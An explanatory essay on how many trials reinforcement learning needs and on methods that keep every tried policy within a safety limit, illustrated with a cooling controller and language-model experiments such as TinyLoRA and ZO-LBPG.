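Training only thirteen parameters still took many trials. Each GSM8K run went through 7,500 problems three times, with four answers per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 scored answers. At the cooling controller's rate of one trial a day, that would take 246 years. For every adapter size, the team tried seven step sizes with three runs each, or about 1.9 million answers if all the runs were full length. Since every adapter size had the same schedule, the experiment shows how few parameters can hold the improvement, but doesn't test whether training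 fewer parameters takes fewer trials.

### One bit per answer

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines, offers a reason why small adapters are enough. A policy gradient multiplies the reward by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. The second factor depends only on the model and the answer it wrote, so all information about which answers are right comes from the reward. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of this information per answer, however many parameters the model has.

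In one of the article's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards could provide at most 320,000 bits of information. The thinnest adapter has 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number, so it should be able to store all the information from the rewards. It matched full training on two sets of mathematics problems. Thinking Machines chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data includes material that improves its mathematics, so the doubt about TinyLoRA applies less to these results. In an experiment with a Qwen model on a larger and harder set, adapters of different sizes and full training all improved the model at almost the same rate.

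Training 8 billion parameters instead of a few million did not noticeably slow learning. This is as expected from Vemula and colleagues' bound on the number of trials for methods that vary actions, which doesn't depend on the number of parameters, d.

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit, and training rarely reaches that limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that the reward provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. By the standard formula for information, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the success rate, an answer provides 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The one-bit limit also applies only to this kind of reward and training method. Partial credit can provide more than one bit, and Thinking Machines notes that a learner that also builds a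 model of its surroundings could learn more from each trial.

A more serious objection is that the number of bits a model receives is a poor guide to how fast it improves. In pretraining, a model gets a few bits from every token of text, while in training on rewards it gets at most one from an answer of 10,000 tokens. Rewards are clearly more useful than this comparison suggests, because whether the model solved a task is always relevant to that task, while much of what it learns from ordinary text is not. The Oxford essay grants this point but still predicts that, because rewards provide so few bits, training on them will improve the chosen tasks and little else.

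TinyLoRA also shows that the number of bits to be learned need not determine the number of trials. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each can store 208 bits, while 90,000 pass-or-fail rewards could have provided more than 400 times as many. The extra rewards may have been needed to average out noise, or the training may have run longer than necessary.

The same argument limits how much information evolution strategies can get from rewards. If a copy's score is the number of problems it solved out of 800, the score has 801 possible values and carries at most 9.6 bits. The 15,000 copies in one of Dailey and colleagues' runs could therefore provide at most about 145,000 bits. That is only 0.012 bits per answer, because the method uses each copy's total and ignores which problems it solved.

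### Counting parameters and trials separately

The experiments differ widely in both numbers. The table counts every scored answer in one training run as a trial and leaves out the runs needed to find good settings.

| Experiment | Parameters trained | Scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Han, two pairs | 0.5 to 7 billion | 12,800 |
| Morris and colleagues, smallest GSM8K adapter | 13 | 90,000 |
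| Thinking Machines, mathematics | 3 million to 8 billion | 320,000 |
| Qiu and colleagues, Countdown | 0.5 to 8 billion | 3 million |
| Dailey and colleagues, Sudoku | 7 billion | 12 million (800 × 30 × 500) |

The run with the fewest trials trained up to 7 billion parameters, while the one with 13 parameters used seven times as many trials. The tasks and the sizes of the gains differ too much to infer a general rule from these figures. The researchers also chose the number of trials in advance, so any run might have reached the same result with fewer.

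Even the smallest of these counts, 12,800 trials, would take the cooling controller 35 years. The language models could go through so many trials because a program could check each answer immediately, and a wrong answer harmed nobody.

### Without pretraining, or with noisier scores

A large model that starts from random parameters is much less certain to learn from few trials. Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from random parameters with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576, and concluded that large populations are necessary for pretraining. Their model learned to predict text, which gives a finer score than pass or fail, so crude feedback doesn't explain why it needed large populations. Dailey and colleagues' digit reader learned from random parameters with only 16 copies, but it had just 60,000 parameters and an easy task.

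The available theory doesn't guarantee success either. Sarkar and colleagues prove that evolution strategies follow the true slope in very large models if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. At 7 billion parameters 1/√d is about 0.000012, and the experiments with populations of 30 used a σ more than 80 times as large. (A condition on how fast σ shrinks sets no exact threshold at a given size, so this is a gap in the proof and doesn't predict failure.)

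Noise slows learning as much as it did for the cooling operator. When the noise term v/σ² in Dailey and colleagues' formula is much larger than the others, the expected gain per update is close to ασg²/√v, minus the loss from random movement. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise halves the first term, and restoring it takes four times as many independent answers per copy. A developer who replaced the program that checks Sudoku grids with users' votes would face this slowdown at every update, in addition to the harm done by the copies those users were judging.

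## How can every policy that is tried be kept within a safety limit?

The cooling controller's score measures only electricity use, so the temperature limit has to be added as a separate constraint. The task is then to find the parameters θ that maximize the average reward J(θ) while keeping every constraint margin positive. The office has one margin, h(θ), which is how far the warmest room stays below the limit. It starts at 2 degrees with the installer's settings. The operator has no formula for J or h, so she can only run a policy and take noisy measurements of both.

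Warmer rooms need less cooling, so the best permitted policy is probably at the limit. As a controller learns and its score improves, it therefore moves towards the limit and has a smaller safety margin.

### Raising a price after a violation

Primal-dual methods set a penalty λ for each degree above the limit and maximize J + λh. They alternate between adjusting the policy (the primal part) and the penalty (the dual part). The penalty rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

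Suppose each extra degree of warmth adds 1 point to the score. Every day the controller warms the room by 0.1 × (1 − λ) degrees. The penalty λ then rises by 0.1 for each degree above 26 °C, or falls by 0.1 for each degree below, but never goes under zero. From 24 °C the room warms by 0.1 degrees a day and reaches the limit after 20 days. Because the room has not yet exceeded the limit, λ is still zero and the room keeps warming until λ reaches 1, about 16 days later, at roughly 27 °C. λ keeps rising while the room is above 26 °C, so the controller overcorrects and cools the room to about 25 °C before λ has fallen far enough to let it warm again. This cycle repeats about every 63 days without settling.

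After the temperature first approaches the limit, the building is too hot on about half of all days. The temperature averages close to 26 °C over a cycle, so the controller passes a test that lets cool days offset hot ones. Adjusting the penalty four times as fast would halve the overshoot, but some overshoot is unavoidable because the penalty responds only after the room has crossed the limit.

In real problems the score and the margin are curved functions, and this curvature can damp the swings. Some methods also add damping. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes one whose final policy is guaranteed to respect the limits. Its bound on the number of trials is of order 1/ε¹⁴, and there is no guarantee that the policies tried along the way respect the limits.

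### Predicting a violation before the step

The 2017 paper *Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces CPO, which adds limits on costs to the trust-region method TRPO. Before each update, CPO uses trials of the current policy to estimate how a new policy would change the reward and each cost. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that stay inside the trust region and keep each predicted cost under its limit.

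As in TRPO, the prediction assumes that both policies meet the same situations. To cover the resulting error, the full theory adds to the predicted cost a safety allowance that grows with the square root of the divergence between the policies. If the estimates were exact, this allowance would keep every update within the limits. But when the discount factor is near 1, the allowance is so large that the steps might be very small, so CPO leaves it out and relies on the trust region alone.

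What remains is the paper's bound on how far one update can reduce the reward, applied to the cost:

overshoot ≤ √(2δ) × γA/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the limit on the divergence and A now measures changes in cost. With γ = 0.99, A = 1 and costs of at most 1 point per step, keeping the possible overshoot to 1 point would require δ to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, roughly two million times smaller than the 0.01 that TRPO uses.

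The paper reports that CPO trained networks with thousands of parameters to control simulated robots while enforcing the constraints. Usmanova and colleagues later tested CPO on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. After 10 to 100 million training steps, CPO's policies still broke the limit in every task and with all three robots. In that test, CPO did not meet even the weakest guarantee, which covers only the policy at the end of learning.

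### A price that depends on the present margin

A log barrier makes the price depend on the margin the policy has now, so it can push back before a violation. With k limits, the learner maximizes

B(θ) = J(θ) + η × (log h₁(θ) + … + log h_k(θ)),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm of a margin falls without limit as the margin approaches zero. The direction of steepest improvement is

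∇B = ∇J + η × (∇h₁/h₁ + … + ∇h_k/h_k).

The first term pushes towards more reward, and each of the others pushes away from a limit with strength η/h, which plays the same role as λ. With η = 0.1, the push away from the limit is 0.05 points per degree at 24 °C and 0.5 at 25.8 °C. At 25.9 °C it reaches 1 and cancels the gain from further warming, so the controller stops 0.1 degrees short of the limit. In convex problems, stopping short loses at most η points of reward for each limit.

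With exact measurements and small enough steps, nothing more would be needed. To handle noisy measurements, LB-SGD, the log-barrier method of Usmanova and colleagues, also uses a cautious estimate of the margin to the safety limit and restricts the size of each step.

### Measuring the margin cautiously

Because the margin is in the denominator, an error in it matters most near the limit. If the true margin is 0.2 degrees and the operator measures 0.4, the push is only half as strong as it should be. In their method for human feedback, Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a confidence width w from the measured average and compute the push from this lower estimate. If the estimate is too low, the controller stays further from the limit than necessary, which is the safer mistake. LB-SGD computes the push from the plain average and uses the lower estimate only to limit the step.

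The precaution requires many trials. Chen and colleagues require the width w to be at most an eighth of the true margin, so that the lower estimate is at least three quarters of that margin. Suppose the daily peak varies with a standard deviation of 1 °C and w is 2.5 typical errors. The operator then needs 100 days of measurements if the margin is 2 °C, and 40,000 days if it is 0.1 °C.

Getting the direction of the update right takes even more trials. An error of w in the margin h changes the push η/h by about ηw/h². Late in learning, h may be about as small as η, so the change is about w/η. To keep this change below η, the operator needs w below η², which by the inverse-square law takes on the order of 1/η⁴ trials per update. If she halves η to finish closer to the limit, each update takes 16 times as many trials.

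### A step that cannot cross the limit

The second precaution limits the length s of each step. Let a be how fast the margin changes along the step, whatever the sign, and let Λ limit how fast that slope itself can change. After the step, the margin is at least

h − as − Λs²/2.

LB-SGD takes a step no longer than

s = h / (2a + √(Λh)),

and substituting this into the line above shows that the loss is at most h/2. With a margin of 2 degrees, a = 1 and Λ = 0.5, the longest permitted step is 0.67, which uses up at most 0.78 degrees. At a margin of 0.2 degrees it shrinks to 0.09. The method puts its lower estimate of h and an upper estimate of a into the formula, so the step stays safe as long as both estimates err on the right side. A further cap on s makes sure that the step increases B.

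A margin that at most halves at each step never reaches zero. The proofs show that it also never becomes so small that learning stops, because near the limit the push outweighs the reward and the margin stops shrinking. It never falls below cη, for some constant c. The result is weaker with several limits, since the proof only shows that the product of the small margins stops shrinking, and one may become tiny while another grows. In Chen and colleagues' version, c is at most 1/12 for one limit and about 0.00001 for three. The number of trials needed to measure the margins grows with 1/c⁴, so in theory the change in c alone means that three limits require about 6 × 10¹⁵ times as many trials as one.

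The proofs also assume that wherever the policy is close to one or more limits, some change of the parameters improves all of those margins at once. This assumption would fail if the building also had to stay above a minimum temperature, and the only way to cool its warmest room was to make its coldest room too cold. Ni and Kamgarpour show that without this assumption, the margin can shrink to the order of e^(−1/η), which is 0.000000002 for η = 0.05 and too small to measure through ordinary noise.

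### How many trials the theory asks for

The total number of trials is the number of updates times the number of trials per update. The table gives orders of growth, leaving out constants and logarithms. The LB-SGD rows are for the version that uses only scores.

| Method and problem | Updates | Trials per update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LB-SGD, non-convex | 1/ε³ | d²/ε⁴ | d²/ε⁷ |
| LB-SGD, convex | 1/ε² | d²/ε⁴ | d²/ε⁶ |
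| LB-SGD, strongly convex | 1/ε | d²/ε⁴ | d²/ε⁵ |
| Ni and Kamgarpour, varying actions | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ |
| Chen and colleagues, human judgements | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ + d³/ε³ | 1/ε⁶ + d³/ε⁵ |

LB-SGD estimates the slope by running altered copies of the policy, which must also be safe. It draws them from a sphere around the current settings, whose radius is limited by the safety margin. Drawing them from a normal distribution would occasionally produce a copy far outside that radius.

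Policy learning is usually non-convex, so LB-SGD's own theory guarantees only that it reaches a point where small permitted changes no longer help much. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the same method can get close to the best permitted policy. They estimate the slope from the policy's random actions, so they don't need altered copies of the policy. Their proof requires the policy to be flexible enough to represent good behaviour and to keep varying its actions. Common policies for choosing from a list of actions stop varying their actions as they settle on one choice, so the designer has to restrict their parameters.

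The constants in this theory are enormous. With one safety limit, the number of trials in the formula also grows with the 22nd power of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99. An operator can use the formula to see how the number of trials changes with ε, but not to decide how many to plan for.

### Tests of LB-SGD

In their own test, on a small grid of positions, Ni and Kamgarpour compared LB-SGD with the damped primal-dual method and a log-barrier method that uses a fixed step. All three stayed within the limits, but Ni and Kamgarpour had to tune the step size of the other two by hand. On a real system, the trials used for that tuning could break the limits. LB-SGD also needed fewer trials than the primal-dual method, though it needed more trials per update as it neared the boundary.

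Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt, a safe search method that uses Gaussian processes. On a simple convex problem with four parameters, LB-SGD needed fewer measurements and took 0.8 seconds of computing time, compared with 213 for SafeOpt. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, which favours LB-SGD because it is sensitive to noise. SafeOpt and other Gaussian-process searches can find the best settings overall, which LB-SGD may miss.

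They also compared it with LineBO, which reduces the computation needed for Gaussian-process search by searching along one line at a time. LineBO worked well when the best settings lay away from the limits, but it could get stuck when they lay on a limit, because few directions there are both safe and better. A random line rarely points in one of those directions, and the chance falls as the number of parameters grows.

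The largest test of LB-SGD was on Safety Gym, with a policy of about 588,400 parameters. Each robot first learned to reach a large goal area, which was then made smaller. A method that adjusts a penalty weight on unsafe behavior had to learn a new weight for the harder task, and it quickly exceeded the safety limit after the switch. LB-SGD kept the robots within the limit but performed slightly worse. This is consistent with the d² in the table because the learner estimated slopes through a learned model of the robot's surroundings. That model's errors break the assumptions of the proof, so the evidence for safety here is only experimental. The guarantee also did not cover the training on the easier task, which produced the safe starting policy.

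### Learning safely from people's judgements

ZO-LBPG, the method of Chen and colleagues, brings log barriers to systems that learn from human votes. Each update has two phases. To measure the margin, the current policy writes N_c responses and several judges say whether each one is acceptable. The method converts the votes into scores with a link function, averages them and subtracts the confidence width. (Near-unanimous votes would give enormous scores, so it continues the link function's curve as a straight line there.)

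To find the slopes, the method makes N slightly altered copies of the policy. Each copy answers one of the same prompts, and judges compare its answer with the current policy's, once for helpfulness and once for each kind of harm. Earlier methods moved all the copies in one shared direction, which gives the right slope on average but can be badly wrong in any single update. ZO-LBPG gives each copy its own direction, so the errors average out within the update. Each copy also uses the same random numbers as the current policy, so their answers match until they choose different tokens.

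The copies stay so close to the current policy that each can lose at most half of the guaranteed minimum margin. The guarantee therefore also covers the copies, and it meets the strict definition of safe exploration.

The method was first tried on a small artificial problem with 18 parameters and three limits, where the team could see the true margins. Over 2,000 updates and ten runs, no main policy or copy broke a limit. The smallest margin of a main policy was 0.081, or 1.6 times η, so the theory's floor of 0.00001 times η is far too pessimistic here. A primal-dual method by Liu and colleagues broke a limit in 66.6% of its main policies. Giving it the shared random numbers only reduced this to 64.1%, which suggests that the cause was swings in its penalty weight rather than noise in the slope. Its average margin in the second half of training was close to zero, as in the cooling example.

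The safe method, ZO-LBPG, learned much less than the primal-dual method. The starting policy scored about 1.44 points below the best permitted one. With many judges and large batches, ZO-LBPG closed about 60% of that gap and the primal-dual method closed 94%. With fewer judges and smaller batches, they closed 35% and 87%.

### The language-model test

The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues froze all of them and trained an adapter with only eight parameters. Two other models scored each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness on scales from 0 to 5, and 256 simulated judges voted at random with probabilities that depended on those scores. The team ran each method three times with different random seeds, using 300 updates per run.

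| | ZO-LBPG | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Main policies with a measured margin below zero | 0% | 43.5% |
| Smallest measured margin | +0.025 | −0.512 |
| Helpfulness over the last 100 updates (start: 2.39) | 2.74 | 2.94 |
| Same, counting only policies within the limit | 2.74 | 2.86 |

With no limit, helpfulness reached 3.52 and the margin fell from about 0.89 to about −0.9 within 60 updates, so the limit did affect what the model learned. A developer who trains in private and releases only the final model could use the primal-dual method and pick one of its safe policies, which were slightly more helpful. ZO-LBPG is the better choice, despite its lower score, when people see the answers given during training.

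The zero in the table is uncertain because each measured margin has a standard error of about 0.05, so the true margin behind a reading of +0.025 could have been negative. But that reading does not suggest a violation, because ZO-LBPG settled at a margin of about 0.17, and the lowest of several hundred readings with that much error would fall near 0.02 by chance alone.

The evidence about the copies is weaker. Each copy wrote a single response, which gives almost no information about its average harmlessness. The team could check only the average over all 512 copies in an update, and that average never fell significantly below zero. It would not have revealed a few unsafe copies among many safe ones.

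The theorem also does not guarantee that this run was safe. The settings allowed a 10% chance of a bad estimate at every update, and the proof adds these chances together, which gives far more than 100% over 300 updates. The evidence that the run was safe therefore comes from the measurements.

For the eight parameters, the team used responses that people had already labelled to choose directions inside the model that separate safe answers from unsafe ones and more helpful answers from less helpful ones. When they instead tried directions taken from the model's own weights, helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed, even though almost every answer changed. The test shows that the method can tune a model along directions already known to matter, but not that it can find those directions.

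### Counting the judgements

In each update, 256 judges assessed 1,024 responses for harmlessness and compared 512 pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. That makes

1,024 × 256 + 2 × 512 × 256 = 524,288 judgements,

or about 157 million over 300 updates. If people had made them at ten seconds each, one run would have taken about 437,000 hours, more than 200 years of full-time work. The primal-dual method used the same batches, so this is the price of learning from votes in this way and not of the safety limit alone.

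More parameters would increase the bound on the number of trials. Chen and colleagues describe the bound's leading term, 1/ε⁶, as independent of the number of parameters, d, which is correct if d stays fixed while ε becomes extremely small. Constants aside, the second term, d³/ε⁵, is larger whenever d³ exceeds 1/ε. With eight parameters, d³ is 512, so the first term is larger only when ε is below about 0.002. At ε = 0.1, the second term is 51 times as large as the first. For an adapter with 3 million parameters, ε would have to be below 4 × 10⁻²⁰ for the first term to be larger.

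The d³ comes from the altered copies. For the slope to be measured to within ε, the copies must stay within a distance μ, where μ is about ε/d. The method multiplies each difference in score by d/μ, which multiplies its variance by d²/μ². The shared random numbers reduce the variance of the unscaled difference to order μ, so the scaled difference has a variance of order d²/μ, or d³/ε. Reducing the error to ε by averaging takes d³/ε³ pairs per update. For judgements, the second term grows faster, as d⁵/ε⁷, because each pair also needs more judges.

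### What has to be true beforehand

All these log-barrier guarantees need a safe starting policy, such as the installer's settings. A carefully trained reference model may provide one for a chatbot, but the method can't start on a new machine that nobody has yet run safely.

The learner must also know Λ, the limit on how fast slopes can change. Where the margin is flat, so that a is zero, the permitted step is √(h/Λ), and a single step can cross the limit if the true Λ is more than twice the assumed one. In the language-model test, Chen and colleagues set Λ to five times the largest curvature they had measured. On a real system, taking those measurements would require running policies before the guarantee applied. For some systems, no value of Λ is large enough. If a chiller shuts itself off below a certain fan speed, for example, the temperature jumps at that point, and the slope on one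 side does not predict the jump.

Finally, the limits apply to averages. The vaccine store's operator could limit the probability of a spoiled batch, since a probability is the average of an outcome that is either 0 or 1. Suppose she allows a daily risk of 0.1% and the true risk is 0.05%, which leaves a margin of 0.0005. Measuring the risk to within an eighth of that margin, allowing for 2.5 typical errors as before, would take 800,000 days, during which the policy she was checking would spoil about 400 batches.

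## How can a model, a simulator or past data replace risky trials?

The log-barrier methods use each batch of trials to choose one step, then discard the data. But after a hundred days near the installer's settings, the cooling operator also has evidence about settings slightly further away. A statistical model can turn that evidence into a prediction with a stated uncertainty, so she can judge some policies before running them in an occupied building.

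### Working outwards from a safe setting

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, fits Gaussian processes to all the measurements so far, one for the score and one for each safety margin. For every candidate setting, it calculates pessimistic margins, which are the predicted margins minus a multiple of their standard deviations, and marks the setting as safe if all of them are above zero. A safe setting is worth testing if its optimistic score is at least as high as the best pessimistic score, since it could still be the best, or if a good result there would show that settings outside the current safe set are safe too. SafeOpt tests whichever of these settings has the most uncertain prediction, adds the result to the data and starts again.

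Suppose the operator wants to know how many minutes later the chillers can start. Daily peaks vary by 1 °C, so she runs each setting for 25 days, which gives an average with a typical error σ of 0.2 °C. Before any trial, her model puts the margin at 0 °C for every delay, with a standard deviation s of 2 °C. She also assumes that the margins at two delays r minutes apart have a correlation of

ρ = e^(−r²/(2ℓ²)), with ℓ = 100 minutes.

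If she measures a margin y at the installer's start time, the model predicts a margin of ρys²/(s² + σ²) for a delay of r minutes, with a variance of s² − ρ²s⁴/(s² + σ²). She measures y = 2 °C and subtracts three standard deviations from the prediction to be cautious.

| Delay (minutes) | Predicted margin (°C) | Standard deviation | Pessimistic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.20 | 1.38 |
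| 10 | 1.97 | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.94 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 1.89 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 1.83 | 0.79 | −0.54 |

A delay of 30 minutes is just acceptable. She runs it next because it is the most uncertain of the safe settings and the most likely to enlarge the safe set. If the margin is 1.5 °C, delays of up to 50 minutes become safe. A third trial, at 50 minutes, has a margin of 1.2 °C, which makes a delay of 60 minutes safe but not yet 70. After 75 days she can start the chillers an hour late, having tested only three settings.

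Engineers have used this approach on real systems. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a flying robot's controller with a version of SafeOpt, and others have applied it to deep brain stimulation. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes such methods as remarkably efficient on real systems but limited to simple controllers with few parameters. LineBO, which searches line by line, can handle more parameters. In 2019, Kirschner and colleagues used it to tune up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, a particle accelerator.

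### Testing only what the search needs

SafeOpt uses many trials to find where settings become unsafe, even far from the best setting. If the operator adds fan speed as a second setting, SafeOpt may run trials to find how slowly the fans can safely run, even though slow fans never save electricity.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, introduces GoOSE, which avoids this by using an ordinary search method that ignores safety to propose the next setting. If the proposal is already in the safe set, the system runs it. If not, GoOSE tests safe settings whose results could show that the proposal is safe too, starting with those that lead most directly towards it. GoOSE also keeps an optimistic set of all the settings that might still turn out to be safe. Once a proposal drops out of that set, GoOSE rejects it and the search method proposes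 another.

In simulated searches over one and two settings, GoOSE lost less reward than SafeOpt. The advantage was larger with two settings, where the boundary of the safe set is longer. Turchetta and colleagues also tested GoOSE on terrain data from Mars, where a simulated rover had to find a path without crossing slopes steeper than 25 degrees. GoOSE found a first path with 30% of the measurements needed by an older method that explores everything it safely can. Another method needed 38% of the older method's measurements and travelled much less than GoOSE, but it isn't guaranteed to find a path.

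The worst case is no better than before. If the search needs information about every reachable setting, the bound on the number of measurements grows roughly in proportion to the number of those settings and to 1/ε², where ε is the required accuracy of the margin.

### The guarantee rests on a guess about smoothness

Every safe setting in the cooling example depends on ℓ, which the operator set to 100 minutes. If the right value is 50, the first trial only justifies delays of up to 15 minutes. The pessimistic margin at 30 minutes is then −1.7 °C instead of 0.04 °C, so the second trial could have put the warmest room well over the limit.

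Besides a length like ℓ, the theory requires a number B that limits how rough the margin function can be, measured by a norm that depends on the assumed correlations. The multiple of the standard deviation that the operator must subtract grows with B, but nobody knows B for a real building. Fiedler and colleagues argued in 2024 that most implementations replace the theoretical multiple with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. Turchetta and colleagues did this too in the GoOSE experiments, setting the multiple to 3 throughout. They also left the function's greatest steepness (its Lipschitz constant) out of the safety calculation because it is hard to estimate in practice.

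One response is to estimate B from the measurements, as Tokmak and colleagues proposed in 2025. Another is to assume only a limit L on the steepness, as in a method by Fiedler and colleagues. L is easier for an engineer to interpret than B. For example, an engineer might assume that the margin never changes by more than 0.02 °C per minute of delay. Both approaches rely less on guesswork, but measurements only give a lower bound on the steepness, because the function could be steeper between two tested settings.

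*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) also relies on L, mainly to save computing time. Updating a Gaussian process takes time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements. The paper's method, CoLSAFE-MDP, instead predicts the margin at a point from a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ, so adding a measurement takes the same time however many came before. This averaging can introduce an error of up to Lλ, which more data does not remove. With the operator's limit of 0.02 °C per minute and an average over delays within 15 minutes, the error can reach 0.3 °C. The method also expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations than the Gaussian-process method used for comparison.

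The tests were simulations on a grid with random rewards and on a map of Martian terrain. On the Martian map, CoLSAFE-MDP took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore and had no safety violations, while the method it was compared with took 10.73 seconds and had one. A single violation is too few to show a difference in safety. The paper also reports that CoLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many safe places, 1,979 compared with 674, but the map it describes has only 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the claim isn't reliable until it is corrected.

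A different objection is that safety sometimes changes abruptly. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, Wachi, Wei and Sui give the example of a stretch of road that becomes dangerous when a pedestrian steps onto it, a change that no sensible length scale describes. Their method, SPO-LF, predicts safety from what the system's sensors detect ahead instead of from its position, so two neighbouring places can get very different predictions. In the cooling example, a sensor that reports when a chiller is about to shut itself off could predict a jump in temperature that a smooth curve would miss. SPO-LF still assumes that a weighted sum of the sensor readings determines safety, and it fails if the sensors don't register what makes a place dangerous.

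### Modelling how the system moves

SafeOpt gets one score and one margin from a day in the building. A model of the building's dynamics predicts the next temperature from the current one and the controller's action. If the controller acts every 15 minutes, the same day provides 96 examples for this model. The model can also simulate a policy that nobody has run, including a neural network with far too many parameters for SafeOpt.

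The model will be wrong in places, so these methods use every model that fits the data. They allow a policy to run only if it meets the safety limit under the worst of these models. They estimate reward more optimistically, favouring policies that appear to earn a high reward or whose trials would provide useful data.

ActSafe, the method of As and colleagues, does this in two phases. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the reward and runs the safe policy that visits the situations where the model is most uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies pass the worst-case test. In the second phase, it maximizes the reward among the policies that pass. The first phase is needed because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and a learner that only pursues reward may never collect the data that would show that this policy is safe. The theory assumes a safe starting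 policy, a known bound B and bell-curve noise. Its bound on the number of episodes grows with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64.

In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking the safety limits. The version without the worst-case test broke the limits but reached a higher reward. A neural-network version that learned from camera images broke the limits much less often than the methods it was compared with, but it still broke them sometimes. It also started with 200,000 steps in which the simulated robot could behave unsafely without penalty.

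### Switching to a known policy in time

During ActSafe's first phase, a building could run poorly for weeks while the controller collects information. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, propose a method called SOOPER that pursues reward from the start and keeps a fallback policy ready. Before each action it checks whether

cost so far + predicted cost of taking this action and then using the fallback < budget.

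The prediction includes a surcharge for the model's uncertainty. If the sum reaches the budget, SOOPER uses the fallback instead.

Suppose the building may accumulate at most 6 degree-hours above 26 °C per day, and the installer's settings are the fallback. At 14:00 the total is 2. The new policy would keep the chillers low for another quarter of an hour, after which the installer's settings would add a predicted 2.5, plus an allowance of 1 for uncertainty. The sum is 5.5, which is below the limit, so the new policy continues. By 14:15 the total is 2.5 and the prediction, including the allowance, is 3.8. The sum of 6.3 exceeds the limit, so the installer's settings take over. As the model improves, the allowance shrinks and the new policy can run for longer.

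The controller practises in simulations from its own model, and each simulated run ends when the fallback would take over. The run's total reward then includes a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would get from there. This teaches the controller to avoid triggering the fallback when it can get more reward without it. When runs did not end early, the controller got no signal that it was triggering the fallback, and it failed to reach the best safe performance in tasks where the most rewarding behaviour was unsafe.

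The choice of fallback can also affect how fast a system learns. In one simulation, a robot that had learned to reach a large goal had to reach a smaller one. With a hand-written fallback that braked, the robot stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than when it fell back on the policy for the larger goal. Two versions that had to learn the new policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

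### Checking a policy against several possible worlds

The safety margin SOOPER adds may be larger than necessary. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL), Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw M complete models at random from those consistent with the data and require each policy to be safe in every one. SBSRL needs at least one of the M models to be close to the real system, and tightens the safety limit slightly to cover the remaining difference. It also sets a minimum amount of uncertainty that each episode must explore. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this minimum, SBSRL runs it.

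The proof says how many models are enough:

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where δ is the accepted risk that none is close enough, n is the number of quantities that describe the system's state, and φ grows as "close" becomes stricter. For a pole on a cart, n is 4. With B = 2 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 8,900 models even if φ is zero. The experiments used 30, and the neural-network version used 5. Extra models cost computing time and no trials, but drawing thousands of them for every update would be slow. Vignola and colleagues say openly that the theorem doesn't cover the neural-network version. Five networks trained on the same data may all be wrong in the same way.

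That version ran on a real, fast remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres to reach a goal. The SOOPER experiments had already used the same set-up.

| Method | What it assumes | Test | Trials on a real machine | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | safe starting policies, known B | simulated pendulum, cart and robots | none | none in the two small tasks, some with camera images |
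| SOOPER | safe fallback, known smoothness bounds | car and simulated robots | five training runs | none reported |
| SBSRL | safe starting policy, known B | car and simulated robots | 75 episodes in each of three runs | none reported |
| CoLSAFE-MDP | safe start, known L, known effect of every action | simulated grid and Mars map | none | none |

Even with "none reported", the car may have touched a tyre. The tests measured the energy of collisions, the limit in the SBSRL test allowed light contact, and both teams plotted averages over their runs. The results are still encouraging, because a version of SBSRL that used only the average prediction of its networks recorded more collision energy on the same car, and SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the policy it started with. But ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all come from ETH Zurich and share several authors, and all the hardware evidence for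 them comes from one type of car, so the next useful test would be by another group on a different machine.

### What a simulator can supply

Each of these methods needs a safe starting point, and a simulator can provide one. If the real system never differs from the simulator by more than a known amount, a policy that stays safe under every difference up to that amount is also safe in reality. Suppose a simulator of the building predicts a peak of 25.2 °C when the chillers start an hour late. The late start is safe if the simulator's error is at most 0.5 °C, but if the error can reach 1 °C, the room might reach 26.2 °C.

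The simulator's error is hard to measure. The operator can compare the simulator with the building under the installer's settings, but a good match there doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for a late start on a hot day. Testing that directly would mean running the trial she wanted to avoid.

Designers therefore vary the simulator's physics at random and train a policy to cope with all the variants. Wendl and colleagues varied properties such as the length of the pole, the friction and the strength of the motors, and penalized actions whose outcome differed between variants. Policies trained this way stayed within the limits while they continued learning in a simulation with different physics. For the car, the training simulator left out the forces between tyres and road, which the test simulator included.

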